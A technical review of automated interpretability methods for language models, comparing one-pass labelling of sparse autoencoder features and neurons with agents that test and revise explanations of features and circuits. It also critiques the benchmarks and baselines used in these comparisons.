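The study started with 10,000 features from a million-feature autoencoder trained on Gemma 2 2B, and could test 2,061 of them. Of these, 1,347 scored at least 0.9 on a standard interpretability test, an excellent result by the usual measure. But when tested on new texts meant to activate them, 82 of the 1,347 (about 6%) were active on half the texts or fewer, including 23 that were active on a fifth or fewer. To check that the new texts were fair tests, human raters compared 62 texts that had failed to activate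 a feature with known examples, without knowing which were which. They rated 79% as indistinguishable from the examples, close to the 83% for texts that did activate the feature.

Most well-labelled features passed, but the true share that failed may be higher than six per cent. Tian and colleagues excluded features that were rarely active and those that stopped being active when the surrounding text was cut short, which they acknowledge may favour simpler features. Average sensitivity was also lower in larger autoencoders, at 0.85 to 0.87 with a million features compared with 0.92 to 0.94 with 65,000. Researchers build larger autoencoders to capture finer concepts, but the features in them miss more cases.

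One known cause is feature absorption. When an autoencoder has features for both "math" and "algebra", training for sparsity can keep the math feature off whenever the algebra feature is on. The accurate label would then be "mathematics other than algebra", but a model that reads only activating passages has no good evidence for the exception. It would have to test an algebra text and see the math feature stay off. An agent that writes its own test texts can do this, and so can a fixed pipeline with a standard step for generating near matches, as Tian and colleagues' method shows.

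In preliminary experiments, Tian and colleagues also found that adding automatically written labels to instructions that contained fifteen examples made the new texts less likely to activate the feature than using the same examples alone. They attributed this to the labels being too general and imprecise.

### Effects on the output

A label based on activating texts describes when a feature is active, but may not explain what the feature does. OpenAI gave the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. It might cause later layers to begin the next word with a capital letter, or it might count sentences. The activating texts would look the same in both cases.

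*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested the GPT-4 labels on two claims: that the neuron is active on all texts about the concept and no others, and that it plays a causal part in how the model handles the concept. Even the labels with the highest confidence had high error rates on the first claim, and their neurons had little or no causal effect. The labels were for neurons, so the result doesn't carry over directly to autoencoder features.

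Some features make sense only through their effects. Paulo and colleagues found one in Gemma that causes the model to write words associated with reputation, but that has no simple description in terms of the texts that activate it. Its detection score was 0.6. They call these output features, and score labels for them by intervention. They amplify the feature while the target model writes, show the resulting text to another language model and measure how probable that model finds the label. The score is

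$$S = \text{average of } \big[\log p(\text{label} \mid \text{amplified text}) - \log p(\text{label} \mid \text{ordinary text})\big]$$

A very strong intervention can make the target model repeat one word, which is easy to label, so features are compared only at equal intervention strength. On one late layer, features with low fuzzing scores had slightly higher intervention scores on average. A feature that scores poorly in the text-based pipeline may therefore still be meaningful, because that pipeline labels features from the text that activates them and not from their effect on the model's output.

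Filling this gap doesn't necessarily require an agent either. A program can calculate which output tokens a feature directly promotes and give the labeller that list along with the passages. In EleutherAI's post, Llama could not interpret a feature active on assorted function words and punctuation until it was also given the promoted tokens, which were "her", "she" and "herself". Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts features and their labels, added such a list to its version of OpenAI's method in May 2025. Like the logit lens, though, the list misses indirect effects.

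### Recent labels

Median scores on Paulo and colleagues' tests have not clearly risen since 2024. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports 0.75 for detection and 0.76 for fuzzing and concludes that most of its labels are faithful. That conclusion is generous, because a label that covers only half of a feature's activating passages can also score 0.75. The target models and autoencoders differ between studies, so the similar scores don't prove that labelling hasn't improved.

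In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen and colleagues made massive changes to the concept labels and found that the scores on many commonly used measures did not change. A high score on one of these measures is therefore little evidence that a label is right.

Researchers now use language models to filter out weak labels as well as to write them. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) proposes a newer way of generating labels, but first screens the existing labels it uses as references. A model checks each label against the feature's passages one by one, then in a second round rates from 1 to 5 how consistently the marked words share one clear property. The instructions tell it to be wary of words such as "things", "terms" and "important words", and not to reward labels that describe only the topic of the whole sentence. A quick reading would be enough to reject some labels in public use. One on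 Neuronpedia appears to be the labelling model's unfinished reasoning about whether the neuron might respond to particular naming conventions.

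## Agents that test and revise explanations of single features

Fixed pipelines usually write a label and then score it, whereas an agent can use a failed test to revise the label and try again. Since 2023 researchers have built several such agents, and most reportedly outperform one-pass labelling. In most of these comparisons, though, the agent had advantages beyond the ability to revise its labels.

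### FIND and MAIA

Nobody knows for certain what a neuron in a real language model responds to, so it is hard to tell whether an agent has explained it correctly. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) avoided this problem by using more than 2,000 artificial functions whose correct descriptions were already known. Some do arithmetic or change strings of letters, and others imitate parts of a language model. An entity function returns a number near 1 for words related to a hidden concept. A relation function maps one thing to another, such as countries to their capitals, sometimes with an exception, such as for all Asian countries. The agent's only tool ran the function on inputs the agent chose.

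When the hidden concept was road transport, GPT-4 first tried "cat", "dog", "fish", "tree", "car" and "house". Only "car" scored high, at 0.98. In the next batch, "bicycle" scored 0.41 and "airplane" scored near zero, so GPT-4 tried more vehicles. "Bus" and "motorcycle" scored above 0.95, while "boat", "helicopter" and "submarine" scored near zero. After four batches, GPT-4 described the concept as ground transportation vehicles.

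Even with GPT-4, the best of the four language models tested, the agent failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. It tended to start its search with everyday words, which reveal nothing if the hidden concept is *The New York Times* or arachnids. It also misread results. After measuring one numeric function at every whole number from −50 to 50, GPT-4 wrote that the output dropped between inputs of −6 and 0, when it had actually dropped from about 8 at an input of 5 to about 1 at an input of 7. The two Llama 2 models often made up outputs without running the function.

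Schwettmann and colleagues also had the language models write descriptions in one pass, from ten inputs and their outputs. All ten inputs came from lists compiled by people, and two were related to the function. In a third condition, the agent started with the ten examples and then ran its own tests. To score a description, another language model picked which of three examples matched it, so guessing would score about 0.33.

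| Language model and functions | Agent alone | One pass, ten examples | Agent starting from the examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, entities | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4, relations | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| GPT-3.5, entities | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| GPT-3.5, relations | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.68 |

The paper's introduction says the agent outperforms non-interactive methods, but on entity functions, ten good examples improved scores far more than being able to experiment did. Once GPT-4 had the examples, further tests did not raise its score on entity functions, but they raised it by 0.18 on relation functions. Exceptions in the relation functions may explain the difference, since ten examples can easily miss that a function treats Asian countries differently.

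In 2024 several of the same researchers applied the approach to vision models with MAIA, a multimodal automated interpretability agent. *AnyBottle* (2026) gives a version of MAIA four of the original's basic tools, which retrieve the real images that most activate a neuron, generate images from text, edit images, and measure the neuron's activation. An edit works like the altered prompt in activation patching. If a neuron is active on a photograph of a dog with a collar, the agent can remove the collar and measure again. The agent is instructed to try one to three prompts or edits at a time, and after 25 rounds the scaffold sends it an instruction to conclude.

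Some of MAIA's early limits came from its scaffold, which required all the code for an experiment to be inside one function and could display results only in set formats. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes a successor, SAIA, that can write several blocks of code per experiment and reuse variables from earlier ones. SAIA can also run on newer language models, so a gain over MAIA could come from the scaffold or the model.

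### Loops for language-model features

SAGE, a November 2025 system from Han and colleagues, uses GPT-5 to repeatedly test and revise explanations of a feature. It starts from the ten passages that activate the feature most strongly, tests competing explanations on texts it writes, and combines the ones it accepts into a final label.

One feature in the model Qwen3-4b was labeled as responding to English negative contractions with "n't". SAGE tried "won't" in its second test and "don't" in its tenth, and the activation was zero both times. The final label covers only "can't". The passages that activate the feature most strongly could suggest this limit if they contained no other contractions, but confirming it required a test. SAGE also found that a Gemma feature for locks in computer code was inactive on "He turned the lock on the door."

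InterpAgent, described in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (May 2026), tests each label by writing a batch of 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not. It measures the activations and calculates seven scores, including detection and fuzzing, then writes a new label to improve the weakest scores. The loop ends after a fixed number of rounds, or earlier if the best label stops changing and new tests find no more counterexamples. If two labels with different meanings do equally well, InterpAgent reports both and marks the feature as polysemantic.

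The first label for one of its features was about knowledge and understanding of technology and troubleshooting. After one round, the label mentioned informal French, which turned out to be what the feature mainly responded to. The French was presumably already in the passages the language model had read, so rereading them might have been enough to correct the label.

*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) revises explanations in a loop that runs no new experiments. GPT-4o describes a neuron and splits the description into separate conditions, which a clustering program then groups. GPT-4o rewrites each group's label for up to five rounds, using only earlier labels and their scores. The system consists of several "agents", but it is a fixed pipeline with feedback.

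One neuron was active on US towns with universities, such as Rolla, Corvallis and Stillwater, but one of NeuronScope's labels for it covers the names of any towns in the world, in any language or script. Checking whether the neuron activates on a sentence about Osaka would have tested that label, but NeuronScope's loop cannot run such experiments. Its scores also rarely reveal that a label is too broad, because they come from passages that activate the neuron.

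### When a feature's effect differs from its trigger

*From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces DAFI, which also investigates how a feature affects the output. In one example, a feature is active on "cat" and "kitten" but, when amplified, makes "cute" and "lovely" more likely. "Cats" would accurately label the trigger, but as with OpenAI's full-stop neuron, the activating passages don't reveal the effect. To find the effect, DAFI amplifies the feature in a text where it is already active and compares the logits before and after. It writes one label for the trigger, one for the effect and a third for the connection between them.

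The cat feature is an illustration, but DAFI found real features of this kind in Gemma 2 2B. One is active on tourism and promotes destinations such as Malibu, Kauai and Puglia. Another is active on "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry", which have no evident connection to it. Among 215 features with good labels for both trigger and effect, the two were the same concept in 29.3%, different but related in 63.7%, and unconnected in 7.0%. These shares are approximate, because two of the researchers agreed on 70% of the 40 features they independently sorted into the three groups.

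DAFI scores the label for the effect against the tokens whose logits changed most:

$$S_{\text{out}} = \frac{\text{rise for promoted tokens that fit the label} - \text{fall for suppressed tokens that fit it}}{\text{total rise for promoted tokens}}$$

Suppose amplifying the cat feature raises the logits for "cute" by 3, "lovely" by 2 and "the" by 1, and lowers "fierce" by 3. The label "affectionate words" scores 5/6, or 0.83. The label "words that describe animals" also fits "fierce", so it scores (5 − 3)/6 = 0.33, below the pass mark of 0.5.

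For the trigger, DAFI writes prompts that should activate the feature and near misses that should not. The input score is the harmonic mean of the two success rates, so it is low if either rate is low. A language model rates the connection from 1 to 5. The agent then repairs whichever part failed and reruns only the affected steps. It stops when all three parts pass, when repairs make no further progress, or after ten rounds. It then returns the result from the best-scoring round. One feature initially passed none of the tests because its label mixed "added" with words about supplements. After five rounds, the label covered "added", "append" and "bolt on", excluded "extra" and "supplementary", and passed all the tests.

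The baseline Token Change finds a feature's effects without an agent. It amplifies the feature, records which tokens become more likely and writes a label from them. It used about 4,800 language-model tokens per feature, compared with 758,000 for DAFI's three labels. Unlike the baseline, DAFI's agent can change the prompt, the token position or the strength of the intervention when the first result is unclear.

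### Three questions about a claimed gain

All four newer systems report improvements:

| System | Tested on | Baseline | Reported result | Tokens per feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 120 features from Qwen3-4b, Gemma 2 2B and GPT-OSS-20b | One-pass labels by GPT-5, using Neuronpedia's method | Generative accuracy from 0.30 to 0.59; predictive accuracy from 0.64 to 0.71 | 796,000, as measured in the DAFI study |
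| InterpAgent | 60 to 1,600 Gemma 2 features, depending on the language model | One-pass label by the same language model | A revised label ranks first for 64% to 83% of features | 17,000 |
| DAFI | 250 features from Gemma 2 2B, 100 of them in the comparison | SAGE for the trigger, Token Change for the effect | Input score from 78.3% to 91.4%; output score from 27.8% to 66.7% | 758,000 |
| NeuronScope | 2,400 neurons from Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-4b | The same system without the revision step | Average correlation from 0.47 to 0.55 | Not reported |

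To judge whether the loop caused a gain, we need to ask three questions:

1. Did the one-pass baseline get the same evidence?
2. Did both methods use the same amount of computing?
3. Did the scoring test resemble the test the agent had been using to refine its answer?

SAGE and its baseline started with passages from the same source and used the same language model, so they began on equal terms. InterpAgent also used one language model to write the first label and revise it. DAFI had an advantage over SAGE because it can keep notes on successful repairs and use them on later features. It was still collecting these notes while it interpreted most of its 250 features, whereas SAGE started each feature from scratch.

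The agents also gain evidence from their test results. In the "can't" example, SAGE's tests showed that the feature was off on "won't" and "don't", information its one-pass baseline never had. A fixed pipeline with a standard step for testing near misses could have produced similar results. None of these studies includes that baseline, so their results can't separate the value of choosing tests adaptively from the value of having test results at all.

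With GPT-4o-mini, InterpAgent made 13 calls per feature, compared with one for the baseline, and cost 34 times as much, though still only about $6 for 1,000 features. A run averaged three minutes, which is shorter than the 10 to 15 minutes the project gives elsewhere. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* does not test the baseline with a comparable budget, for example by keeping the best of 13 independent attempts.

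The paper's main measure also favours the loop. It ranks the one-pass label together with up to four revised labels and counts how often each comes first:

| Language model and layer | One-pass label | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet, layer 17 | 16.7% | 16.7% | 21.7% | 21.7% | 23.3% | 60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, layer 17 | 20.5% | 24.5% | 17.5% | 17.5% | 20.0% | 200 |
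| Gemini 2.5 Pro, layer 13 | 21.0% | 27.0% | 18.0% | 21.0% | 13.0% | 100 |
| GPT-4o-mini, layer 17 | 34.0% | 6.0% | 18.0% | 19.0% | 23.0% | 100 |
| GPT-4o-mini, layer 13 | 39.1% | 9.1% | 17.6% | 16.2% | 18.1% | 1,500 |

If all five labels were equally good and their scores independent, each would win 20% of the time, so one of the four revised labels would win 80% of the time. Gemini's revised labels won almost exactly that often. Claude's won on 50 of 60 features, compared with the 48 expected by chance. With GPT-4o-mini, the one-pass label won more often than the label from any single round.

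The scores are not fully independent, because revised labels often resemble one another. If all four labels performed identically, they would beat an equally good one-pass label only half the time. The right benchmark is therefore between 50% and 80%, and the reported win rates do not show that revision helped. Comparing only the final label with the first, on new texts, would be much more informative.

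DAFI tried to limit token use in one comparison. It gave Claude Code the same language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and the same analysis steps on 25 features, but let it decide what to change. Claude Code could not start another round once it had used as many tokens as DAFI. Since it could always finish its first round, it still used 3.1 million tokens per feature, four times as many as DAFI, and passed all the tests on only two features. Without the limit, it passed on 19 and used 13.3 million tokens per feature. DAFI passed on 80% of its 250 features with far fewer tokens. This suggests that an agent can use fewer tokens when it has prescribed repairs and notes from earlier features than when it chooses its own changes. Because both systems are agents, the comparison doesn't measure how much a loop improves on a single pass.

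One-pass methods may also improve. *SAEVerbalizer* fine-tunes part of a language model to describe a feature directly from its direction. Once trained, the model needs no example texts or experiments, and it works on features that were not in its training data.

On average, SAGE almost doubled generative accuracy but raised predictive accuracy by only 0.07. To measure generative accuracy, a language model writes sentences from the label, and the score is the share that activate the feature to at least half its highest known strength. SAGE runs nearly the same test throughout its loop. Predictive accuracy is simulation scoring on held-out passages, and it did not improve in one layer of Qwen3-4b.

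Some of the gain in generative accuracy may also come from how SAGE writes its labels. One label lists "Darmstadt", "hamstring" and "Armstrong" as triggers. A language model that writes sentences from this label can score well just by repeating those words.

InterpAgent uses the same seven scores to guide its revisions and to rank the results, and the scores are noisy. Two of the revised labels for the French feature have almost the same meaning, informal French in discussions of technology and troubleshooting. For one label, the texts that should have activated the feature did so 2.53 standard deviations more strongly than the controls, but for the other they did so 0.72 standard deviations less strongly. InterpAgent writes new test texts for each label, which probably explains the discrepancy, and some of its rankings may depend more on the texts than on the labels.

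DAFI reports the same scores that determine when it stops and which round it keeps. When the output score is low, the agent may also replace the prompts or change the strength of the intervention, which can produce a different list of promoted tokens. A later round may therefore score higher because its tokens are easier to describe. GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as a second judge, agreed with 87.1% of the pass decisions on the output score, but it judged the same token lists, so its agreement doesn't rule out this effect.

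Liu, Li and colleagues also tested DAFI on steering, which gives more independent evidence because the loop had not optimised for it. They used DAFI's labels and scores to select which features to keep when steering Gemma 2 2B towards 500 concepts. Averaged over different shares of features kept, steering with the selected features did 23.2% better than steering with all of them. They did not repeat the selection with first-pass labels, so the result supports DAFI as a whole but does not show whether its revisions helped.

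### Removing the loop

The cleanest experiment would give a language model the same tools, test texts and budget but prevent it from using one result to choose the next test. None of these studies included it. Han and colleagues varied only the number of starting explanations in SAGE, and the test-and-revise loop ran in every version. Predictive accuracy was 0.648 with 5 starting explanations, 0.664 with 10 and 0.667 with 15.

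When NeuronScope removed the revision step, the average correlation fell by about 0.08. But the full version writes eight candidate labels in each of up to five rounds and keeps the one that scores highest on the same kind of measure the paper reports. Choosing from 40 independent rewrites, without any feedback, might produce much of the same improvement.

DAFI's scores before revision come closest to the missing experiment. The first pass already includes test prompts and an intervention, but nothing has yet changed in response to the scores. Across 250 features, revision had these effects:

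| Measure | First pass | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| Input score | 83.3% | 93.3% |
| Output score | 32.5% | 69.5% |
| Rating of the connection, from 1 to 5 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Features that pass every test | 20 | 200 |

The loop contributed less to labels for triggers than to labels for effects. For 161 of the 250 features, the weaker of the two input success rates did not change. On the 100 features used to compare DAFI with SAGE, DAFI scored 82.1% on its first pass and SAGE's final score was 78.3%, so 3.8 points of the 13.1-point lead that Liu, Li and colleagues report were present before any revision. The output score more than doubled, but it is also the score that the agent could raise by changing the intervention.

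Most features did not need new searches for triggers either. In a separate run, DAFI started without collected passages. Instead, a program placed each of 255,994 vocabulary tokens at the start of a text and measured every feature. The agent could then request more scans with different surrounding words, but it did so for only 5 of 100 features. The input score still rose from 72.7% to 88.5%, so most of the improvement must have come from revising labels and test prompts rather than from further scans.

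One of the five exceptions gives the strongest support here for adaptive experiments. No single token activated the feature. The agent then put "Despite" before each token in a random sample of 50,000, and four of the pairs activated it. When the agent repeated this with the whole vocabulary, 39 pairs did, including those with "soundness", "flawless" and "reassurance". Testing every pair of tokens in advance would have taken about 66 billion texts. However, ordinary passages that activate the feature would probably also have contained "Despite", and reading them would have taken much less work than scanning tokens.

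DAFI also needed fewer rounds when it had notes on earlier features. On 50 held-out features, the share that passed every test rose from 58% with no notes to 92% after DAFI had worked through 120 other features, while the average number of rounds fell from 4.0 to 2.4. Most of the gain in the pass rate came from the first 20 features. Much of what the agent learned by trial and error could therefore be written as general instructions, and a fixed pipeline could follow at least some of them from the start.

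## Agents that explain circuits, compared with one pass

Agents seem better suited to explaining circuits than single features, because one component's role in a circuit often depends on another's. For example, an S-inhibition head in the IOI circuit is hard to understand without knowing about the name movers whose attention it changes. In March 2026, Haklay and colleagues compared an agent with a one-pass system at explaining circuits, using Claude Opus 4.1 and the same interpretability tools for both. The agent did about as well, with no consistent advantage.

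### The same tools on six published circuits

Human researchers had already explained all six circuits and sorted each circuit's components by role, such as name mover. These published roles served as the correct answers.

| Task | What the target model has to predict | Target model | Components | Groups | Share in the largest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | The person who receives the drink | GPT-2 small | 18 heads | 6 | 22% |
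| IOI | The same | Pythia-160M | 14 heads | 7 | 29% |
| Greater-than | An end year later than 1732 for a war that began in 1732 | GPT-2 small | 8 heads, 4 MLP layers | 2 | 67% |
| Acronyms | "O", after "Chief Executive Officer" and "CE" | GPT-2 small | 8 heads | 3 | 50% |
| Coloured objects | The colour of one of several objects in a list | GPT-2 Medium | 27 heads | 3 | 41% |
| Entity tracking | The object in a given box | LLaMA-7B | 64 heads | 4 | 63% |

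The IOI circuit in GPT-2 small has 18 heads here, not 26, because the list leaves out the backup name movers.

The agent can write its own altered prompts for patching, while a program picks the one-pass system's altered prompts at random from the task's data. In IOI, a randomly chosen prompt usually differs from the original in both names, the place and the object, so the result is harder to interpret than one from a carefully chosen pair. The agent could therefore get better evidence, as well as revise its hypotheses. Once every component has a description, Claude sorts each system's descriptions into groups without running more experiments.

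For two of the three scores, GPT-5 reads a description and picks the published role that fits best. The first score is the share of components whose descriptions GPT-5 matches to the right role, and the second is the share of groups. The third score, which doesn't need a judge, pairs the system's groups with the published ones to get the most overlap, then counts the components that belong to both groups in a pair. Haklay and colleagues analysed every component three times, grouped each set of results five times and averaged the scores.

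Neither system consistently matched the human explanations. The agent made 6,382 tool calls, but its extra experiments did not lead to consistently higher scores.

This result does not establish that the two systems are equally good. The acronym circuit has only eight heads, so one head changes the component score by 12.5 points. Some tasks also do a poor job of separating good explanations from bad ones. If GPT-5 matched every description to the largest group, the score would be 67% on greater-than and 63% on entity tracking. The two published groups in the greater-than circuit are the MLP layers and the attention heads, so a system could place every component correctly just by knowing its type.

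### Doubtful answers and unscored work

Some of the published roles may be wrong. Earlier researchers had described head 6 in layer 2 of Pythia-160M as a previous-token head, which attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this pattern, so Haklay and colleagues tested the head on 150 samples of general text. The previous token received the most attention in only 42% of them. The head may behave more regularly on IOI sentences, but its label is at least incomplete.

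The problem is bigger for the entity-tracking circuit. Its published explanation describes 40 of the 64 heads as value fetchers, which attend to the object in the requested box and copy it. When the researchers checked these heads on 500 examples, only 12 of the 40 attended most to the correct object in more than half of the examples, and one did so in only 2%. A system that accurately described a head that departs from the published explanation would lose a mark. This affects both systems, so it disadvantages the agent only if the agent noticed more of these exceptions than the one-pass system did.

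The scores also don't reflect how a system reached its description or most of what the description contains. For example, head 9 in layer 9 of GPT-2 small is a name mover. The one-pass system described it in one sentence as copying the name of the person who isn't acting. The agent tested the head on other verbs, sentences with three people, and sentences about companies, and concluded that it works only for human names. Both descriptions fit the published role, so the agent's finding about companies would not raise its score. Haklay and colleagues consider the agent's ability to test and refine its ideas a key advantage that their scores can't measure.

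But not all of the additional detail is reliable. The agent concluded that this head carries information about position, not the name itself, which is hard to reconcile with Wang and colleagues' finding that name movers copy the name they attend to. GPT-5 could still match the description to the right role, so the scoring can miss the agent's mistakes as well as its discoveries. A fairer test would use each description to predict how the head behaves on new sentences, including ones about companies, and compare the predictions with measurements.

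### Memory of the IOI circuit

Claude had probably seen the answers to at least one task during training. When Haklay and colleagues asked it what it knew about the IOI circuit, with no tools or web access, it listed individual heads and their roles. It put 16 of the 18 heads in the right groups and wrongly added two heads to the duplicate-token group. GPT-5, the judge, also remembered parts of the circuit, but less accurately.

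It would have been easy to miss that Claude recognised the task. Claude didn't mention this during the analysis, and most of its descriptions avoided the published terms, although the one-pass description of head 9 in layer 9 used "name mover". The descriptions also contained errors, even though Claude could recall the answers when asked.

Claude did not recognise the entity-tracking circuit, but it could guess roughly how such a circuit would work. The circuit would have to connect each object with its box, store the connection, find the box mentioned in the question, and copy the object to the output. This resembles the published explanation. A system with a list of plausible roles needs only enough evidence to match components to them, and the results prepared for the one-pass system may be enough. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how well either system would explain circuits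 that work in unexpected ways.

To test how much Claude relied on memory, the researchers mixed noise into the results of the experiments:

$$(1-\alpha)\cdot\text{real result} + \alpha\cdot\text{scrambled result}$$

A scrambled result contains the same numbers in a random order. Suppose the logit lens gives "Mary" a probability of 0.9, and scrambling moves the 0.9 to "lamp". At $\alpha = 0.7$, "Mary" gets about 0.27 and "lamp" about 0.63. If Claude were only reciting from memory, the noise would make little difference.

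Accuracy on the IOI task fell substantially for both systems when $\alpha$ was above 0.7, and changed little at lower values. The fall shows that Claude was not simply reciting the published roles. The small change at lower values is harder to explain, because "lamp" may already be more probable than "Mary" there. Memory could have helped the systems. They could also have compared prompts, because scrambling promotes a different word each time while the correct name keeps a fairly high probability.

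The test doesn't establish that the experiments were necessary, either. Fully scrambled results can mislead Claude into a wrong answer even if it would have answered correctly with no evidence. This is more likely because the agent's instructions require it to base its conclusions only on experimental results. Running both systems with the tool outputs left blank would measure how well they do from memory and guesswork.

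### Swapping the weights of two heads

Haklay and colleagues also developed a measure that doesn't depend on published roles. It tests how much the target model's predictions change when two heads exchange weights. If the heads do the same job, the predictions should barely change.

An attention head has one set of weights that determines where it attends (the KQ circuit) and another that determines what it writes (the OV circuit). The researchers swap each set separately and measure how far the probabilities for the next token move. They use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, or JSD, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. The distance between heads $h_1$ and $h_2$ is

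$$d(h_1,h_2)=\frac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{\mathrm{JSD}_{KQ}(h_1,h_2)}+\sqrt{\mathrm{JSD}_{OV}(h_1,h_2)}\right)$$

averaged over 40 prompts. A silhouette score then measures how well a proposed grouping fits these distances. For a head with an average distance $a$ to the rest of its group and $b$ to the nearest other group, the score is

$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

If $a$ is 0.1 and $b$ is 0.4, for example, the score is 0.75. A negative score means the head is closer to another group than to its own. The table gives average scores for all six circuits except greater-than.

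| Circuit | Random groups | Published groups | Agent, mean | One pass, mean | Agent, best run | One pass, best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| IOI, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Entity tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 | −0.09 | −0.08 |

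The agent has the higher mean on the two IOI circuits, and the one-pass system does on the other three. Most of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. The one-pass system's lead on entity tracking is an exception.

The best one-pass run on the original IOI circuit scored as high as the published grouping. The measure doesn't require reference answers, so researchers could run the one-pass system repeatedly and keep the most coherent grouping, without any adaptive experiments.

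The measure evaluates only the grouping, so a system could describe every group wrongly and still score highly. A system that remembers the published groups will also still tend to do well. On four of the five circuits, groupings with higher silhouette scores agreed better with the published ones, but on Pythia-160M there was almost no relationship. Even the published groups for coloured objects score only 0.02, so either those groups are poor or the measure misses what their members have in common.

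### HYVE on circuits with known answers

Khan and colleagues tested HYVE, their agent for explaining circuits, on *AgenticInterpBench*, a benchmark of 84 small circuits with 163 components in total. Each circuit started as a short program in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer (the type of network behind language models). A compiler turned the program into a small transformer, and further training made its weights look more natural. Each step of the program stayed in a known component, so the researchers knew what each one did. They left out two famous IOI circuits from the original collection because agents might remember the answers.

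One of the circuits calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". Given c, x, a, it returns 0, 1/2, 1/3. An MLP layer marks each "x", and an attention head in the next layer averages the marks over all positions up to the current one.

HYVE, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, found that the MLP layer's output for "x" was very different from its outputs for other tokens, which were all similar. It hypothesised that the layer detects "x". To test this, it patched another token's output into the position of an "x", and then did the reverse. The model's answer changed almost exactly as if the token itself had changed, so HYVE accepted the hypothesis.

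HYVE has to assign each component one of five role types, describe what the component does in that circuit, and infer the task of the whole circuit. Two language models grade the written answers, and the lower grade counts. For 17 components, human annotators also rated from 0 to 2 how well the planned experiments tested the hypotheses.

| Language model | Task accuracy | Role type accuracy | Description quality | Code that runs without errors | Quality of planned tests | API cost of all 84 circuits |
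|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 1.71 | $77 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.93 | 1.24 | $148 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 1.41 | $34 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.71 | Self-hosted |

The role types are fairly easy to guess because two of the five apply only to attention heads and the other three only to MLP layers. Always choosing the most common type for each kind of component would be right for 104 of the 163 components, or 64%. Qwen's 67% is barely better than that, and even Claude's 79% is a modest improvement. Description quality is a more informative measure, and every model scored below 0.6 on it.

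When Khan and colleagues removed the validation stage, task accuracy fell by between 1 and 14 points, depending on the language model. It fell from 0.75 to 0.65 with Claude and from 0.83 to 0.69 with Gemini. Gemini's drop is about 12 of the 84 circuits. It is unlikely to be due to chance, because Gemini's task accuracy had a standard deviation of only one point in three repeated runs on 31 circuits. Claude's had a standard deviation of five points, so its ten-point drop could more easily be due to chance.

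Without validation, HYVE still planned its own observations and wrote code to carry them out, so this experiment does not compare an agent with a one-pass system. Removing validation also removed revision, because HYVE proposes a new hypothesis only after a test has refuted the last one. The lost accuracy could therefore come from the missing test results, the lack of revision, or both.

### Why validation fails

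Validation can't help much if the tests are poor or don't run. HYVE's hypotheses were usually reasonable. In the sample of 17 components, GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini each based 16 hypotheses fully on what they had observed, but Qwen did this for only seven.

Planning a decisive experiment was harder. For the attention head that calculates the running fraction of "x" tokens, one plan was to replace the head's output with its average value and see whether the model's answers got worse. This can show that the head is needed, but not whether it attends equally to all earlier positions or mainly to each "x". One of HYVE's descriptions wrongly stated that the head favours the "x" positions, when its attention is uniform. A test of where the head attends could have caught the error.

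Broken code was the other main obstacle. GPT-5.4 planned the best tests, but about half of its code failed to run, while Claude had weaker plans and code that nearly always ran. The annotators agreed only moderately about plan quality, so small differences in those ratings mean little. The code failures are easier to fix, and Khan and colleagues suggest giving the agent more restricted functions. This would reduce its freedom but might make its experiments more useful.

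HYVE allows up to three hypotheses per component. Claude was the most likely to find one that its tests supported within that limit, and GPT-5.4 was the least likely of the three commercial models. Qwen left many components unresolved. Models that resolved more components tended to give better final explanations.

Khan and colleagues attribute GPT-5.4's low rate to code failures. Its more demanding tests may also have contributed, because wrong hypotheses are less likely to pass them. The same language model proposes the hypothesis, designs the test and decides whether the result supports the hypothesis. So when HYVE resolves a component on its first hypothesis, the component may have been easy to explain, or the test may have been weak.

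### Right answers without a causal test

Khan and colleagues found that Claude Code matched HYVE's task accuracy of about 77%, even though it intervened on fewer than half of the circuits and sometimes did not load the target model at all.

This is possible because the agents receive examples of each circuit's inputs and outputs. In one circuit, the input 2, 4, 6 produces 6, 12, 18. Given a few more examples with lists of different lengths, a language model can infer that the circuit multiplies each number by the length of the list, without examining the circuit's internals. HYVE's instructions tell it to trust the examples if they conflict with the mechanism it has found. Task accuracy therefore partly measures how well an agent recognises patterns in data.

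Interventions are unnecessary if the goal is only to learn what a circuit calculates and the examples make that clear. But examples may not show how the circuit calculates it, because different mechanisms can produce the same outputs. A circuit could find the running fraction of "x" tokens by averaging marks, as the benchmark's circuit does, or by counting the "x" tokens and dividing by the position. The same task description would be correct for both, but the description of at least one component would have to differ.

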